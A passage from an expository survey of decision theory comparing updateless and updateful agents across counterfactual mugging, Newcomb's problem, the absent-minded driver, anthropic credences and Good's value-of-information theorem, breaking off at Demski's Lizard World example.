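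A decision problem, in his sense, is a process (possibly random) that takes a decision procedure and returns a world and a utility. It can query the procedure at several decision-points, including ones that never occur in the world it returns. For example, when the coin lands heads, Omega works out what the agent would do on tails. The process has no access to the procedure's source code, so an agent cannot be penalized simply for following FDT.

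Demski prefers the design view because it exposes a defect in some problems. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent is told that smokers have the lesion more often than non-smokers. But if everyone in the problem follows CDT, everyone smokes, and smoking no longer indicates who has the lesion. The statistics are then false for the agents who receive them. Looking at a single decision-point doesn't reveal this mismatch, because the agent's beliefs there may look coherent.

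He calls a problem calibrated for a procedure when the beliefs that the problem gives the agent match what actually happens with that procedure in place. There are two ways to make this precise:

- **Observation calibration.** Take the worlds that the problem returns, with their probabilities, and keep those that fit the agent's observation. The agent's beliefs must match the probabilities in this group.
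- **Subjective-state calibration.** Take every occasion on which the problem consults the procedure in a given state of belief, including occasions that Omega only imagines. The beliefs must match what is really the case on those occasions.

In counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, Omega consults the agent's decision procedure about tails whichever way the coin lands, hypothetically on heads and for real on tails. An agent that is certain of tails satisfies observation calibration, because the coin really did land tails in every returned world that fits what it saw. But if the agent updates, it refuses to pay, and so does worse on average than an updateless agent.

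The same agent fails subjective-state calibration, because the coin has landed heads in half of the cases where it is consulted. To pass, it must believe, even when it sees tails, that there is a 50% chance that the coin landed heads and that it exists only in Omega's imagination. Given those beliefs, paying has an expected value of $4,950, provided the agent cares about the money its real counterpart gets, so an updateful agent can pay too. This condition favours updateful choice because it requires the agent to have the information that such a choice needs.

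Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to allow more problems, though he says he might come to think the two equally general. UDT's advantage under observation calibration also depends on his explicit premise that one should judge procedures by their average result on a problem. A critic who judges acts at decision-points can accept all his definitions and still reject that premise. The design view also gives no reason to dismiss Bomb, because the predictor is fallible. A procedure that takes Left can therefore meet the bomb, and its beliefs at that point can be perfectly calibrated.

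Demski also argues, without relying on averages, that an agent is a collection of decisions that serve common purposes, and that good advice should not set those decisions against each other. Refusing to pay on tails saves $100 but loses $10,000 on heads. Demski allows, however, that an agent may care only about the real world and may treat the way the coin landed as part of what determines its values. Such an agent could refuse without any conflict between its decisions. He has not fully worked out this idea.

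Demski also concedes that UDT needs a prior, which decision problems do not supply. A problem gives the procedure a decision-point, with beliefs that already reflect the observation. That is enough for EDT, and for CDT if causal information is added. Suppose an agent knows that the coin landed tails but has no record of how likely heads was. It should pay if its prior for heads was 50% and refuse if it was 0.5%, but it cannot tell from its present beliefs which prior it had. UDT therefore defines a best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but no single procedure that is best for all of them. He calls this a real disadvantage, though a small one if the agent already comes with a prior.

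### A theorem about teaching everyone one theory

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often call one theory better than another without defining "better". He takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one decision theory, perhaps through education. He measures a decision theory d by E(U(d)), the population average of U(d), where U(d) is the utility a person would get if they were made to follow d.

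He also proposes a new theory, personal decision theory (PDT). A PDT agent picks the act it expects to be best for itself, whereas a CDT agent, as he defines it, picks the act with the best average effect in the population. Suppose smoking makes 70% of people better off and 30% worse off, and each person gets a utility of 1 from the act that suits them and 0 from the other. The average utility is 0.7 if everyone follows CDT, because everyone smokes, and 1 if everyone follows PDT, because each person does what suits them.

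Sjölander proves that no decision theory scores higher than PDT, given two assumptions:

1. The beliefs that agents use to apply their theory are correct. For a PDT agent, this means knowing exactly what utility each act would bring it.
2. A person's decision theory affects their utility only through the act they choose. In symbols, U(a, d) = U(a) for every act a and theory d.

By the first assumption, a PDT agent chooses the act that is worth most to it. By the second, following a theory is worth as much as the act it recommends. Each person therefore does at least as well under PDT as under any other theory, and so does the population on average.

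The argument depends largely on the first assumption, that PDT agents know their own prospects perfectly while CDT agents know only population averages. A CDT agent that could use the same personal information would choose the same acts as a PDT agent. Sjölander suspects that some authors already understand CDT this way.

PDT evaluates single acts and takes everything about the agent's actual situation as given, including any prediction already made. It is therefore not updateless, and it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Sjölander points out that the theorem does not apply there, because the agent's theory can influence the prediction, and so the money, whichever act follows. The second assumption also fails in counterfactual mugging. When the coin lands heads, the agent does nothing, yet its payment depends on the theory it follows.

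He therefore compares the theories directly in Newcomb's problem. Let x be the small sum, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. CDT agents gain x by taking both boxes but lose zΔ on average because the large sum is missing more often. CDT therefore scores higher only if Δ < x/z. With sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, Δ would have to be less than a tenth of a percentage point. PDT scores the same as CDT if the predictor treats alike all theories that lead to the same act.

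So the measure relies on a view that defenders of policies hold and critics dispute. It scores a theory by the average result of having people follow it, which is close to the engineer's question that Schwarz considers the wrong test. But the measure alone does not favour updateless choice, since PDT does best whenever the second assumption holds. The theorem covers cases in which judging acts and judging policies lead to the same choice, so it does not settle the disputed cases.

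### Predictors that could exist

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks the debate has lasted 57 years because people have discussed Newcomb's problem too abstractly. He describes a facility that could be built with present technology. The predictor examines each participant, and may consider facts such as age, course grades and place of birth. It fills the boxes before the participant sits down with pencil and paper to think about the choice. The predictor only has to be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, which doesn't require high accuracy.

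In such a case, Neal argues, common sense favours taking both boxes, as CDT recommends. The participant can reconsider the question freely, and no amount of thinking can now change what is in the box. But he thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of the mind (roughly, that the right processing is enough for consciousness), the simulation would itself be conscious. CDT would then recommend taking only one box, because participants could not tell whether they were the simulation, whose choice does affect the contents of the box.

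This is a good defence of CDT against EDT, but a weaker objection to updateless theories. If the forecast rests on age and place of birth, changing the agent's policy would not change the forecast, so an FDT agent also takes both boxes. MacAskill counts that as a failure of FDT, but if Neal is right, it is the correct answer. When the predictor runs a simulation, FDT and Neal's version of CDT both take one box. Standard Newcomb problems also do not test updating, so they cannot settle what an agent should do once it has seen tails or a bomb.

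Neal and Sjölander can also both be right about the same facility. Someone choosing after the boxes are filled gains $1,000 by taking both. But a policy-maker deciding years earlier what to teach should favour one-boxing if teaching it would shift the predictor's forecasts by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Why take the average?

Even if an agent should compare whole policies, that doesn't mean it should compare them by their averages. It could rank them by their worst branch instead. It would then refuse to pay Omega, because paying loses $100 on tails and refusing loses nothing. It would also avoid the bomb, because the worst result of taking Left is burning to death. It would reach both verdicts without updating on anything, so the recommendations that critics find strange come from combining updatelessness with averaging.

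The usual case for averaging utilities rests on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A. Defenders of the axiom usually consider each branch separately. If C comes up, the choice of gamble makes no difference, and if C does not come up, the agent would rather have A.

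Paying Omega does not violate the axiom, because the policies of paying and refusing also have different results on heads and so have no common C. The difficulty is that the defence of the axiom relies on the agent setting aside what would have happened in the other branch, which an updateless agent does not do.

Arguments that people who violate the axiom will lose money have a similar gap. In a pattern made famous by the economist Maurice Allais, a person prefers a sure $1 million to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. This violates independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of nothing mixed in.

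Suppose this person holds the 11% chance of $1 million. They pay $1 to swap it for the 10% chance of $5 million, which is run in two stages, with an 11% chance of passing the first and then a 10-in-11 chance of winning. If they pass the first stage, they pay another $1 to swap the remaining gamble for a sure $1 million. They have then paid $2 to return to the prospect they started with. Someone who chose a whole policy at the start and kept to it would still violate independence, but they would refuse the second swap and so would not pay to end up where they began.

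In *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), Ihor Kendiukhov argues that dropping the axiom need not make an agent irrational or exploitable, and that the agents with the least reason to change themselves may be ones that violate it. He favours ergodicity economics, which evaluates a gamble by how it works out for one agent over time. For example, a bet that multiplies one's wealth by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails raises it by 5% on average. Yet one win and one loss together leave 90% of the starting amount, so someone who keeps betting everything will almost certainly end up poor. (An agent that maximises the average logarithm of its wealth would also refuse, so the example tells against averaging money more than against averaging utility.)

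A defender of UDT can apply the independence axiom to whole policies instead of single branches, and UDT's ranking satisfies the axiom at that level. This shows that the theory is coherent, but it is not a reason to accept the axiom. An updateless agent also cannot simply rely on the branch-by-branch reason for accepting it.

In some cases, repetition is a better reason to judge a choice by its policy's average result. If an agent expected 100 muggings with independent coins, always paying would leave it worse off only if every coin landed tails, which has a probability below one in 10³⁰. Even a very cautious agent might accept that risk. But Nesov's agent meets Omega only once. In Bomb, the predictor would have to make on the order of a trillion trillion predictions before a mistake became likely, and an agent that burns to death has no later rounds in which to make up the loss.

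## Can an agent that updates reach the same decisions?

An agent that sees tails and updates gives heads a probability of zero, so paying Omega looks like a pure loss. But Omega must predict what the agent would do on seeing tails. If it simulates the agent to find out, the simulated agent sees tails even when the real coin has landed heads. An agent that sees tails then cannot rule out heads, because it might be the simulated one, and it may have an ordinary causal reason to pay.

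### Might the agent be the prediction?

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, first apply this idea to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated, and gives each possibility a credence (a degree of belief) of 1/2. If it is simulated, taking one box causes the real agent to find an extra $1,000,000. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected value, by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500, so CDT recommends it. CDT would recommend one-boxing at any credence in being simulated above about 0.1%.

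The calculation assumes that a simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. If each agent cared only about its own money, a simulated one would gain nothing from either choice and a real one would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes, so CDT would again recommend taking both. Wei Dai's selfish agent, which takes the box without the bomb, reasons the same way.

In counterfactual mugging, suppose Omega runs the simulation only if the coin lands heads, because it needs a prediction only in that case. The request to pay then goes to a simulated agent on heads and to the real agent on tails. With a fair coin, an agent that sees tails should give credence 1/2 to being simulated and 1/2 to being real. Demski's subjective-state calibration requires these credences, and they make paying worth $4,950 on average, the same as the ex ante value of the policy.

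This reasoning differs from that of functional decision theory (FDT), though both lead the agent to pay. An FDT agent treats its decision as settling both the prediction and the real act, while this agent thinks its decision settles only one of them and doesn't know which.

Many predictors would not run a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with the prediction if behavior is what makes something a copy of the agent, since anything certain to choose as the agent does would then count as a copy. This asks a lot more of the agent than the original argument did, because the agent has to wonder whether it is a conclusion in somebody else's reasoning rather than a detailed simulation.

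### The absent-minded driver

Even without a predictor, an agent can be unsure which of several linked decisions it is making. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at the second he won't remember having passed the first. As the LessWrong page *absent minded driver dilemma* points out, his two decisions are linked only by his poor memory.

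If he can't randomise, his best plan is to continue at every exit, which gets him to the motel. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving now would be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4, or 2, so he wants to drop the plan, even though his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. If he then reasons that he would have left at the first exit, he must conclude that he is at the first exit now and should continue after all.

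Randomising improves his prospects. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3.

Suppose he adopts this plan and comes to an exit. Over many trips, he would reach the first exit every time and the second on two-thirds of trips. Three-fifths of all his arrivals at an exit would therefore be at the first, so he gives the first exit a credence of 3/5 and the second 2/5. If he reasons causally, he treats his present choice as affecting only this exit and assumes he will follow the plan at any later one:

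| Choice now | If at the first exit (3/5) | If at the second exit (2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

(Continuing past the first exit is worth 2 because at the second he has a one-third chance of getting 4 and a two-thirds chance of getting 1.) He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

For any plan p, his credences are 1/(1 + p) for the first exit and p/(1 + p) for the second. Continuing then beats leaving by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is the slope of V divided by the average number of exits he reaches. So he is indifferent between continuing and leaving exactly when a small change to the whole plan would make no difference.

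Not everyone agrees that the driver should reason this way. He might think that the probability he picks now will also apply at the second exit, if he has yet to reach it. With a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first exit, he would then want to continue with probability only 1/3. The only plan he would keep is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 at the start, less than 4/3.

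Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), argue that there is no paradox, because the driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should think that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They find both ways of reasoning plausible and have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, though their original paper calls committing to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

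### Two ways to count oneself

The driver's credences follow a rule called thirding, or the self-indication assumption. This rule weights each decision point by how often, on average, the agent will be there. A branch in which the agent decides twice therefore gets twice the weight of an equally likely branch in which it decides once. Another rule, halving, corresponds to the self-sampling assumption. It gives each branch its ordinary probability, then divides that probability among the agent's decision points in the branch.

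The names "thirder" and "halver" come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. On waking, thirders give heads a probability of 1/3 and halvers 1/2.

A variant of counterfactual mugging shows why the choice of rule matters. Suppose Omega simulates the agent before tossing the coin. On heads, only the simulated agent faces the request for money. On tails, the simulated agent faces it first and the real one later. Thirding gives each of these three situations a credence of 1/3. Halving gives 1/2 to the one on heads and 1/4 to each of the two on tails. As in the original problem, the policy of paying has a positive ex ante value at any price below $10,000. The four combinations of rule and decision theory set these limits:

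| Combination | Pays if the price is below |
|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | $10,000 |
| CDT with halving | $20,000 |
| EDT with thirding | $5,000 |
| EDT with halving | $10,000 |

A CDT agent counts only what its present choice causes. Paying gains $10,000 if the agent is in a simulation on heads, changes nothing if it is in a simulation on tails, and loses the price if it is real. Under thirding, the gain and the loss have equal weight, as they do before the coin is flipped. Under halving, the gain has twice the weight of the loss, so the agent would pay $15,000 for an even chance of $10,000.

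An EDT agent expects that if it pays now, it pays in every situation that looks the same. It already counts the full result of its policy in each branch, so it needs only the ordinary probabilities of the branches. If it also used thirding, it would count the tails branch twice. So the pairings that match the ex ante value are CDT with thirding and EDT with halving.

The driver's case fits this pattern. Under halving, a driver who plans to continue with probability 2/3 has a credence of 2/3 that he is at the first exit. A causal reasoner would value continuing at 5/3 and leaving at 4/3, so he would depart from the plan. An evidential reasoner would value every plan at the exit as he did in the bar, so he would keep the best one. Thirding has an odd consequence, which Piccione and Rubinstein credit to Grove and Halpern. In the bar, the driver would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the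 trip, but at the first exit he reaches, he would refuse it because he now values the trip at 8/5.

Betting arguments against a rule for assigning probabilities often pair it with the wrong decision theory. Piccione and Rubinstein consider a problem in which a coin toss determines whether an agent faces one decision point or two. At each point, they offer a bet to a halver, who gives each coin result a probability of one half. The bet wins $1.10 in the branch with one point and loses $1 in the branch with two. Each bet looks worth 5 cents on its own, but an agent that always accepts loses 45 cents on average, because it loses twice in the second branch. An EDT halver would foresee the double loss and decline.

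EDT with halving has its own problem when the linked decisions do not look exactly alike. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) constructs a set of bets that evidential reasoners accept even though together they guarantee a loss. Beauty could avoid the loss by never treating her decision in a white room as evidence about her decision in a black one, but this would be unreasonable if a brain examination showed that the colour of the room has no influence on her decisions.

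Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, say instead that the driver should continue with probability of about 0.53, and that no other rule protects him from a series of bets that guarantees a loss. In their model he is uncertain about both his final destination and the time. If the two time periods have equal weight, a plan p is worth 2p(4 − 3p)/(1 + p) to a driver who sees an exit, which is highest at about 0.53. EDT with thirding, the combination that pays Omega too little, gives the same formula. Even if their claim about bets is right, a driver who follows their rule averages about 1.28 per trip instead of 1.33.

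### What if the predictor is not a copy?

In these examples, every linked decision is made by an exact copy of the agent or by the same agent at another time. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can also recover the best policy when something depends more loosely on the agent's policy. In their model, the agent chooses a policy that gives each action a probability. Other parts of the world, which they call dependants, then act with probabilities that are functions of the agent's probabilities. A dependant might be a predictor, a twin or the agent itself under medication.

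In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and 0.25 if it takes both. Before the prediction, the expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing. We can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. Under thirding, the agent then assigns probability 1/3 to being simulated, and CDT favours one-boxing by about $333,000.

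Such a story exists only for some kinds of dependence. If a dependant acts on a fixed number of simulated choices, the probability of each of its actions must be expressible as a polynomial in the agent's probabilities with no negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues show that this condition is also sufficient, and that enough simulations can approximate any other continuous dependence as closely as desired.

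Their more general method, generalised generalised thirding, doesn't need to assume any simulations. It weights each dependant by how strongly its behaviour responds to a small change in the agent's policy. The 75% accurate predictor responds half as strongly as an exact copy would, so it can have a weight of 1/2 and the real agent a weight of 1. The agent's credence in being the predictor is then 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, as before. When the agent imagines being a dependant, it also assumes that its choice affects that dependant's action only to the appropriate degree.

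The main theorem applies when every dependant's behaviour is a differentiable function of the agent's policy, with no jumps or kinks. A CDT agent with these credences is then content to follow a policy if and only if the ex ante value does not slope upwards from that policy towards any action. The best policy always meets this condition. Applying the method to each observation separately extends the result to agents with several possible observations.

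CDT recovers an evidential standard here, because Cooper and colleagues compute the ex ante value by conditioning on the agent's policy. By this standard, the best policy is to take one box even if the predictor used only the agent's genes. A CDT agent with ordinary beliefs would not bind itself to take one box in that case.

The theorem fails if the dependence can jump. Consider the predictor that fills the box only if the agent's probability of taking one box is at least 95%. The best policy is exactly 95%, and a CDT agent will randomise only if it is indifferent between its options. Some choice of credences might make it indifferent when the visible sum is $1,000. But those same credences would leave it preferring both boxes if the sum were $2,000, although 95% would still be the best policy. (In their framework, credences may not depend on the payoffs.)

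Cooper and colleagues prove a stronger result. In at least one problem with a jump, no theory of self-locating credences makes CDT compatible with the best policy if the agent meets two modest conditions. It must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot arise under its policy. The theorem also requires dependants to randomise independently each time they act, and the paper shows that this assumption cannot be dropped either.

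### Keeping to the best policy is not the same as finding it

Even where the theorem holds, it proves only that an updateful agent already following the best policy has no reason to leave it. An agent following a much worse policy may also have no reason to leave it.

Cooper and colleagues' own example involves twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She believes that Theodora behaves, on each occasion, as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and copied the majority choice with probability 5/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under thirding her credence in being simulated is 6/7. CDT then permits three policies:

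| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best one available, and the middle one is the worst. At 0.36, a small change in either direction would improve her prospects, but the slope there is zero, so CDT leaves her indifferent. Always defecting is harder to escape, because every small move away from it makes things worse.

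William MacAskill's bomb problem has a similar trap. Suppose the predictor simulates how the agent responds to a bomb in Left, and a simulated agent cares only about what happens to the real one. If the agent expects to take Left, a real agent will almost never see a bomb, so an agent that sees one is almost certainly simulated and should take Left. If the agent expects to take Right, the predictor will put a bomb in Left, and both the real agent and the simulated one will see it. The agent's credence in being real is then about 1/2. Switching to Left would save the real agent $100 if the agent switching is simulated, but would burn that agent to death if it is real, so it keeps taking Right. Thirding and CDT support either policy once the agent expects to follow it, while UDT compares the two policies' average results and recommends Left, which has the better average.

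EDT with halving avoids some of these traps but not all. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) restates a 2022 result by Oesterheld and Conitzer for problems where all the linked decisions are the agent's own. In these problems, every ex ante best policy is stable under EDT with halving, and every policy stable under EDT with halving is stable under CDT with thirding, but neither statement holds in reverse.

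Their example has two decisions. In one situation, which the agent may face twice without knowing it, it chooses L, C or R. In another, it chooses X or Y. Writing each letter for the probability of that choice, a policy is worth 5 × L × R × X + R × Y. Three policies show the difference:

| Policy | Value | CDT with thirding | EDT with halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C, then X | 0 | stable | not stable |
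| Always R, then Y | 1 | stable | stable |
| L or R with equal chances, then X | 1.25 | stable | stable |

Under the first policy, a CDT agent sees nothing to gain, because choosing L or R once can never produce the 5. An EDT agent expects to make the same change both times, so it switches to mixing L and R. But it can't improve on the second policy, because that would require changing its behaviour in both situations and it considers only one at a time. UDT 1.0 has the same problem when it asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands.

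Finding the best policy can be very hard. Tewolde and colleagues show that even deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. An approximate CDT equilibrium, a policy that an agent using CDT with thirding would see almost no gain in changing, is probably easier to find, and the agent can search for one by making repeated small improvements. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) adds that a CDT equilibrium exists in every game of this kind, including games with several players. An agent with limited time might reasonably settle for an approximate one, but it would give up the guarantee of the best average that makes updateless choice attractive.

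### Deciding without self-locating credences

Thirding and halving lead to the same choices when each is paired with the right rule for choosing, so the agent may not need these credences at all. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes an agent that assigns no probability to being one copy or another. The agent identifies every decision linked to its own, acts as if it controlled them all, and weights the branches by their ordinary probabilities.

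In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty's preferences take the place of her credences, so what looked like a disagreement about probability becomes a difference in what she wants. Suppose that each time she wakes, someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, buying at price c is worth 0.5 × 2 × (1 − c) − 0.5 × c, so she buys whenever the ticket costs less than 67 cents, as a thirder using CDT would. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, buying is worth 0.5 × (1 − c) − 0.5 × c, and her limit is 50 cents.

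Applied to counterfactual mugging, this theory is very close to UDT. The agent's response on tails is linked to Omega's prediction of it, the branches keep their even chances, and the agent pays, whether Omega ran a simulation or made the prediction some other way. But a critic who is certain of being real and of having seen tails will ask why heads should still count for half, and the theory has no justification for this beyond its own rule. The simulation argument provides one by challenging the critic's certainty of being real, but only if Omega's method could have produced someone in the critic's position.

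## What can go wrong when the agent's starting beliefs are poor?

An updateless agent ranks policies by their average result, which depends on how much weight it gives each branch. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 on average only if the agent gives heads and tails equal weight. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post, raises the question of where those weights come from. They come from the agent's prior, so "better on average" means better according to the beliefs the agent started with.

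Suppose the agent's prior gives heads a probability of 50%, but Omega's coins land heads only once in a thousand tosses. The agent expects to gain an average of $4,950 per mugging, but over many muggings it loses an average of about $90 per mugging.

The agent can recover from this kind of mistake if its prior allows for the truth and Omega tosses a new coin every week. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to fair coins and to coins that land heads 0.5% of the time. When a coin lands heads, Omega's payment depends on what the agent would have done on tails that week, after the same earlier tosses. The agent's answer in a given week therefore affects its payoff in only two branches, heads and tails that week. The probability of the earlier tosses is a common factor in the prior probabilities of both branches, so the best policy is to pay whenever heads has more than about a 1% chance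 given those tosses. After seven tails in a row, the chance is about 0.9%, so the policy is to refuse the eighth request.

This agent never updates, but it learns from the record as an updating agent would. Learning becomes much harder when a branch stays linked to others no matter how much the agent observes.

### Why free information normally helps

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that updates. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the result to a puzzle about betting on a horse. A bettor has two probabilities that the horse will win, one based only on the jockey and the other on many more facts. The puzzle is why the bettor should use the second if each is correct relative to its evidence. Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had all given similar arguments before Good.

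The proof compares choosing an act now with choosing one after making an observation. Here e is a possible observation, P(e) is its prior probability, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of act a after updating on e.

**Choose now**: the highest value, over acts a, of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e).

**Look first**: Σ P(e) × [the highest value, over acts a, of EU(a | e)].

An agent that looks before choosing can use the best act for each term of the sum, instead of the same act for all of them, so its total is at least as high as if it chose now. The two totals are equal only if a single act is best after every observation. For the walker with the umbrella, seeing the forecast first cuts the average cost from $2 to $1.40 a morning.

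Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now* (2017), point out that Good's theorem requires more than a free observation. The agent must also expect to update correctly and maximise expected utility, and observing must not affect anything on which the success of its acts depends. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021), describes a case that violates the last condition. A predictor puts $1 in a black box if she expects the agent to look out of the window to check for rain, and otherwise puts $2 in a white box. The agent thinks these two cases are equally likely.

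If a CDT agent doesn't look, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it becomes confident that she foresaw this and takes the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by its earlier beliefs. So the agent would rather not look, even though looking is free and the weather has nothing to do with the money.

In counterfactual mugging, the proof fails at a slightly different step. Suppose the agent hears of the game before the toss and can either give a binding answer at once or wait to see the coin. A binding promise to pay is worth $4,950. The formula values looking first at $5,000, the average of the best result on heads, $10,000, and the best result on tails, $0. But no policy earns $5,000 on average, because Omega pays on heads only if the agent would have paid on tails. An updateful agent that waits will refuse on tails, so it gets nothing whichever way the coin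 lands. The proof assumes that what the agent would do after one observation doesn't affect its payoff after another, the same assumption that lets the ex ante value be split into a separate part for each observation.

Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker principle, which they call Conditionality. Under this principle, an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. Someone choosing between a bet on heads and a bet on tails could let the choice depend on whether it rains tomorrow. They would then have four plans to choose from, including betting on heads whatever the weather and betting on tails whatever the weather. Since those two plans are the same as the original bets, the best of the four is at least as good as the better original bet. The bettor never has to learn whether it rains, because a computer could check the weather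 and place the bet.

An updateless agent chooses a policy that covers everything it might observe. Being able to respond to information gives it more policies to choose from. By its own prior, the extra options cannot leave it worse off, provided that others react to the policy it picks and do not punish it for the ability itself. But the agent uses that prior to rank the policies, so if the prior is poor, the policy it picks may do worse in practice.

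### What does it cost to let actions depend on information?

In February 2024, Martín Soto argued that agents face a basic trade-off between learning and strategy. An agent that lets its actions depend on a fact can fit them to the world, but it loses the benefits of acting the same way in different branches, and others can take advantage of how it would respond to the fact. The agent faces this choice for every fact it might learn, and it has to use its prior to decide.

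Soto's example is the trillionth digit of pi. A quiz host may ask whether the digit is even, and Omega may use it in place of a coin. Suppose the agent is sure to meet both, the host pays $1,000 for a correct answer, and the agent initially thinks odd and even equally likely:

| Use of the digit | From the host | From Omega | Total on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With both | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
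| With neither | $500 | $4,950 | $5,450 |
| Only with the host | $1,000 | $4,950 | $5,950 |

The last policy gives up nothing. As Soto acknowledges, the conflict disappears when an agent can foresee exactly where a fact will help and where it will hurt. Real agents cannot list these situations in advance, so they have to adopt general rules about which kinds of information to act on, possibly before they understand what the information is for.

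Soto argues that if the agent learned everything first and then decided what to use, that decision would depend on everything it had learned, so the strategic benefit would already be gone. If the decision did not depend on what the agent had learned, the prior would still determine it. Agents with different priors will also decide differently, and Soto knows of no rule that works for all of them.

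He compares a fully updateless agent to a gambler who maximises expected wealth, doing extremely well in a few branches and losing heavily in the rest. Gamblers who limit their bets tend to last longer, and updateful agents might outlast updateless ones for a similar reason. But he notes that updateful agents may lose most of their resources to others who exploit them, so it is unclear which kind would do better over time.

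### Paying every week for one toss

Abram Demski tests how long an agent should go on trusting its prior in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Omega tosses a coin once and then returns every week. If the coin landed tails, it asks for $100 each time. If it landed heads, it pays $10,000 in every week in which it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that always pays has these cumulative results:

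| Weeks | Tails | Heads | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| 10 | −$1,000 | +$100,000 | +$49,500 |
| 52 | −$5,200 | +$520,000 | +$257,400 |
| 520 | −$52,000 | +$5,200,000 | +$2,574,000 |

The updateless agent never stops. A policy of paying for n weeks and then refusing is worth n × $4,950, so each extra week of paying adds the same amount, whatever the agent has already lost. (If Omega keeps coming forever, the sums are infinite unless later money counts for less. If each week counts for 0.1% less than the week before, all the payments on tails together are worth −$100,000 and all the prizes on heads are worth $10 million.)

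If a new coin were flipped each week, an agent that pays would almost certainly come out ahead over a year. But if a single coin flip decides every week, the agent has a one-half chance of ending up worse off however long the game lasts, so repetition doesn't make the prior's average safer to rely on.

Demski suspects that many readers who would pay in the first week will feel foolish by the hundredth, having paid $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that never happened. That feeling is weak evidence that the hundredth payment differs from the first, because the agent already knew in the first week that the coin had landed tails and has learned nothing about it since. Anyone who thinks the hundredth payment is a mistake because the coin landed tails has the same reason to refuse the first.

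The argument for paying forever does rely on utility being linear in money. Demski considers an agent that starts with $500 and expects five visits. Instead of averaging its final wealth in the two branches, it multiplies the two amounts, a rule he bases on the idea of a fair bargain between branches:

| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
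| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Two payments are best. An ordinary updateless agent would reach the same answer if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth and it gave each side of the coin a 50% chance, because maximising the average logarithm is the same as maximising the product. It would plan from the start to pay twice, then stop because it was running short of money on tails. It would still give heads as much weight as before.

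### Lizard World

In Demski's other example, the agent's prior gives some probability to being born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they reward newcomers whose policy is to behave that way, including in situations that arise only on Earth. The agent then finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks it for $100.

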